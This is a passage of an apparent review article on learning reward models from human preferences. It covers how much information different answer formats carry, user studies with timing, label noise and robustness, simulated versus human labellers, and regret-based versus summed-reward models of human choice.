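| Answer | Possible answers | Upper limit (bits) | Upper limit per item read (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
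| Comparison with ties | 3 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 10 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Ranking of five | 120 | 6.9 | 1.4 |

A ranking of five contains ten pairs but fewer than ten bits, because some of the pairs follow from others.

An answer provides the maximum possible information only if every possible answer is equally likely and the annotator makes no mistakes. An annotator who picks the wrong item 10% of the time provides at most 0.53 bits per comparison. If annotators give nearly everything a 7, 8 or 9, a ten-point rating provides no more information than a comparison that allows ties. Some of the information in a rating may also reflect the annotator's strictness, which doesn't help the reward model.

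The information an answer adds also depends on how well the reward model can already predict it. If the model correctly gives one item a 95% chance of being preferred, the comparison adds only about 0.29 bits on average. The choice of items can therefore matter more than the form of the question.

A rating on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" carries up to 2.3 bits of information. Lambert notes that developers commonly keep only the winner, which leaves at most 1 bit.

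### Timing people

The most direct way to compare costs is to give people the same amount of time with each method. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this with ten people who use reinforcement learning in their work. Each spent 21 minutes comparing pairs of clips of a hopping robot and 21 minutes comparing groups of clips. In the group version, people could browse a map of similar behaviours and choose what to compare, and one judgement between two groups produced several pairwise preferences.

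The group version produced 86.7% more preferences than the pairwise version, with a lower error rate measured against the true reward (10.8% compared with 12.8%). Policies trained on its preferences scored 1,043 on average, compared with 648 for the pairwise version, but the difference was not statistically significant with ten participants. Participants found the pairwise tool easier to use. The time limit did not include the half hour participants spent learning the two tools, which would matter for a small project.

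The paper's simulations show that the choice of measure can change which method performs better. A simulated user made 400 comparisons on each of six tasks, either between pairs or between groups. Scores are scaled so that the middle half of all runs falls between 0 and 1.

| Method | Preferences produced | Lead over pairs, equal comparisons | Lead over pairs, equal preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
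| Pairs | 400 | | |
| Groups chosen by the system | 1,209 | 0.41 | −0.59 |
| Groups chosen by the user | 690 | 0.69 | 0.34 |

System-chosen groups appear better than pairs when the number of comparisons is equal, but the difference isn't significant. They are significantly worse when the number of preferences is equal. Neither count reflects how many clips a person has to review, and comparing two system-chosen groups can involve up to 16 clips instead of two.

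The paper's main claim is that letting the user choose groups raises the policy's returns by 69.34%. This figure seems to be a difference of 0.69 on the normalised scale rather than a percentage increase, because the published leads add up exactly (41.30 + 28.04 = 69.34). The simulated user also chose groups by their true average reward, which a real person can only estimate.

Other recent studies measured effort instead of time. In *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025), people used pairwise comparisons, full rankings and a new slider method. The slider method led to better outcomes than pairwise comparisons (p = 0.05) but took more mental effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared two groups of 12 people. On a standard workload questionnaire, the group that answered preference questions rated the physical demand at 3.8, and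 the group that guided a robot's arm by hand rated it at 31.7. The study found no sign that the questions were more mentally demanding. The two groups came from separate studies, so other differences could have contributed, though such a large gap in physical effort is unsurprising.

### Three kinds of robustness

A reward model may be robust to mistaken labels, to a change of environment, or to a policy that optimises hard against it. Robustness to one of these is weak evidence of robustness to the others.

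Researchers usually test the effect of mistaken labels by corrupting some of the labels and retraining. The result depends on whether the errors are spread evenly across all pairs, as in the tests of LiRE, or occur mostly in close pairs, as in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*. Neither test covers mistakes that annotators share. If annotators all overrate long answers, collecting more labels only strengthens the reward model's bias toward length.

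A small error in a reward model that is harmless in one environment can determine what a policy does in another. Suppose a robot earns 50 for delivering a parcel, but its reward model wrongly gives it 0.1 for every step it spends on a doormat. If the training rooms have no mats, nobody will notice the error. In a room with a mat, the robot can earn 100 by standing on it for 1,000 steps, which is twice the reward for a delivery. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) points out that some environments magnify small errors in this way, so an accurate reward model can't guarantee a policy's performance unless we know where the policy will run.

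Optimising a policy hard against a reward model pushes it towards the reward model's mistakes. If a reward model scores 99% of responses correctly but gives the other 1% an undeserved top score, a randomly chosen response has a 1% chance of being a mistake. When a developer samples 64 responses and keeps the highest-scoring one, that chance rises to 47%. Accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't reveal this problem. To detect it, researchers have to keep training the policy and check it with something other than the reward model, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their rubric judges.

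### Simulated and human labels

Most of the evidence on robots in the earlier sections comes from simulated feedback. Instead of a person, a program compares the clips, usually by adding up the true reward over each one and preferring the higher total. The researchers then score the policy with the same true reward. A standard reward model's main assumption is that people also choose by total reward, so these experiments can't show what happens when they don't.

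People don't always prefer the clip with the higher total reward. In a study in *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with the total displayed above each one. For one type of comparison, most still preferred the clip with the lower total, because a high-scoring movement can look clumsy or indirect.

In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained the same method on human and simulated labels to make a simulated walker stand, walk or run. The table gives each policy's score relative to that of a policy trained on the true reward.

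| Task | First round, human | First round, simulated | After last round, human | After last round, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Human labels worked better than simulated ones at first, when the clips showed mostly random movement, but worse once the walker was close to doing the task properly. The researchers suggest that people find it hard to guide the last improvements. Part of the gap could also come from scoring the policies with the true reward, which also produced the simulated labels. If people have a different idea of what it means to stand well, policies trained on their labels score lower even when the labels express that idea accurately.

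The researchers also collected these human labels with unusual care. Fifty people judged each pair, and the majority answer became the label. With 200 pairs in each of ten rounds, that is about 100,000 judgements per task, although each policy learned from only 1,000 labels. A project with one annotator per pair might see a larger gap.

Simulated labels are still useful for developing methods, since few teams could afford to repeat such an experiment for every design choice. But many methods are tested only with simulated labels. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024) reviewed 45 studies of preference learning from 2012 to 2024. Fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors, and only 41% of those had included non-experts.

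Muslimani and Taylor got more encouraging results with their own method, which starts by teaching the reward model to give poor recorded behaviour a low reward. It beat a standard comparison method with simulated feedback, and again with 16 human participants on two simple balancing tasks. A method's advantage with simulated feedback can therefore carry over to human feedback, even if the resulting policies don't score as well.

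### Summed reward and regret

Simulated labels and standard reward models share the assumption that people judge a clip by its summed reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead judge the quality of the decisions in it. Their measure is regret, the amount of reward that a clip's decisions give up compared with the best possible ones. When actions have predictable results,

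regret = V(start) − [summed reward + V(end)]

where V is the most reward the system could still collect from a given state. The chance of preferring a clip then follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with minus its regret in place of its reward.

A delivery van loses 1 point for every step until it reaches its destination. In clip A, it starts 5 steps away and drives 2 steps in the wrong direction. In clip B, it starts 20 steps away and drives 2 steps towards the destination.

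| Quantity | Clip A | Clip B | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | −2 | −2 | Either, 50% each |
| Regret | 4 | 0 | B, 98% |
| Summed reward + future reward | −9 | −20 | A, almost always |

The last row shows the bootstrapped return, which *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses to model how people choose. It favours A because the van ends up closer to its destination, however badly it drove. The same answer to the same question could therefore imply three different things about the reward.

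Knox and colleagues tested summed reward and regret as predictors of 1,812 choices made by 50 people in a delivery game. The participants first learned what each event was worth in dollars, so the researchers knew the true reward. The average cross-entropy loss was 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, equivalent to giving each actual choice a probability of 50%, 54% and 57%. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual choices well.

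Reward models based on regret led to near-optimal policies more often than summed-reward models when training sets were small, but both kinds always did so with about 180 choices or more. However, the researchers had added a second batch of pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without it, that model's policies did worse than choosing actions at random.

One reason is that summed reward can fail to distinguish rewards that favor finishing from rewards that favor carrying on. If the van gains 1 per step instead of losing 1, the best plan may be to avoid the destination forever. But this change adds 2 to every step, which raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted choices between them don't change. Regret does change, because the best decisions are different.

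*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why standard methods work even if people judge by regret. A standard method trained on such choices learns how much worse each action is than the best one available. The best action scores 0 and every other action scores less, so a policy that maximises this score still behaves optimally. But if small errors make the learned scores around a loop add up to slightly more than 0, the policy can collect reward by going round it indefinitely.

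The debate over summed reward and regret matters less when a language model answers a single prompt. Both responses start from the same prompt and nothing follows them, so the two measures rank them the same way. The rankings can differ in a longer conversation, where a clarifying question may earn little reward by itself but lead to a much better answer later.

### What a wrong choice model does

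Regret also rests on a questionable assumption, that the system will act perfectly after the clip ends. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but an annotator who expects the car to make mistakes should prefer the longer road. In the paper's human study, changing what people believed about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences. So two annotators with the same values can give opposite answers if one trusts the car more.

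In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit a given preference model by changing how they collected the preferences, instead of changing the model. Showing participants each clip's regret or summed reward brought their choices close to the model, and so did training them to judge clips by one of those measures. Rewording the question had a weaker effect that depended on the model and setting. Only training and rewording are practical, since a developer who could display the true reward wouldn't need to learn it. When participants applied their training to a new task, their choices no longer fitted one of the models, possibly because of fatigue.

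Ratings, corrections and demonstrations need a choice model, an account of how annotators decide what feedback to give, as much as comparisons do. If an annotator rates driving clips by the quality of the decisions, a reward model that treats the ratings as summed reward will learn the wrong reward. Collecting more feedback of this kind will increase the model's confidence in that reward without correcting the error.

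Assuming the wrong model of a person's biases can harm reward inference more than the biases themselves. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with various biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead. Reward inference worked fairly well when the robot was given the correct model of each person's bias, but much worse when it used the standard model for everyone. For example, a person who plans only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too far away for them to consider. A robot using the standard model then infers that the larger reward isn't worth much to them.

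Hong and colleagues studied how accurate a choice model has to be to learn rewards from demonstrations. They proved that a tiny error in the model can lead to an arbitrarily large error in the reward, using an artificial case in which the person's behaviour differs from the model at exactly the actions in the dataset. Under a smoothness assumption, the average squared error in the reward's parameters grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. The assumption roughly means that raising the reward of something a person already prefers never makes them stop preferring it. In their grid worlds and a lunar-landing game, including with human demonstrations, small errors in the model caused only small errors in the reward. But they also found a simple navigation task that breaks the assumption, so developers can't assume it always holds.
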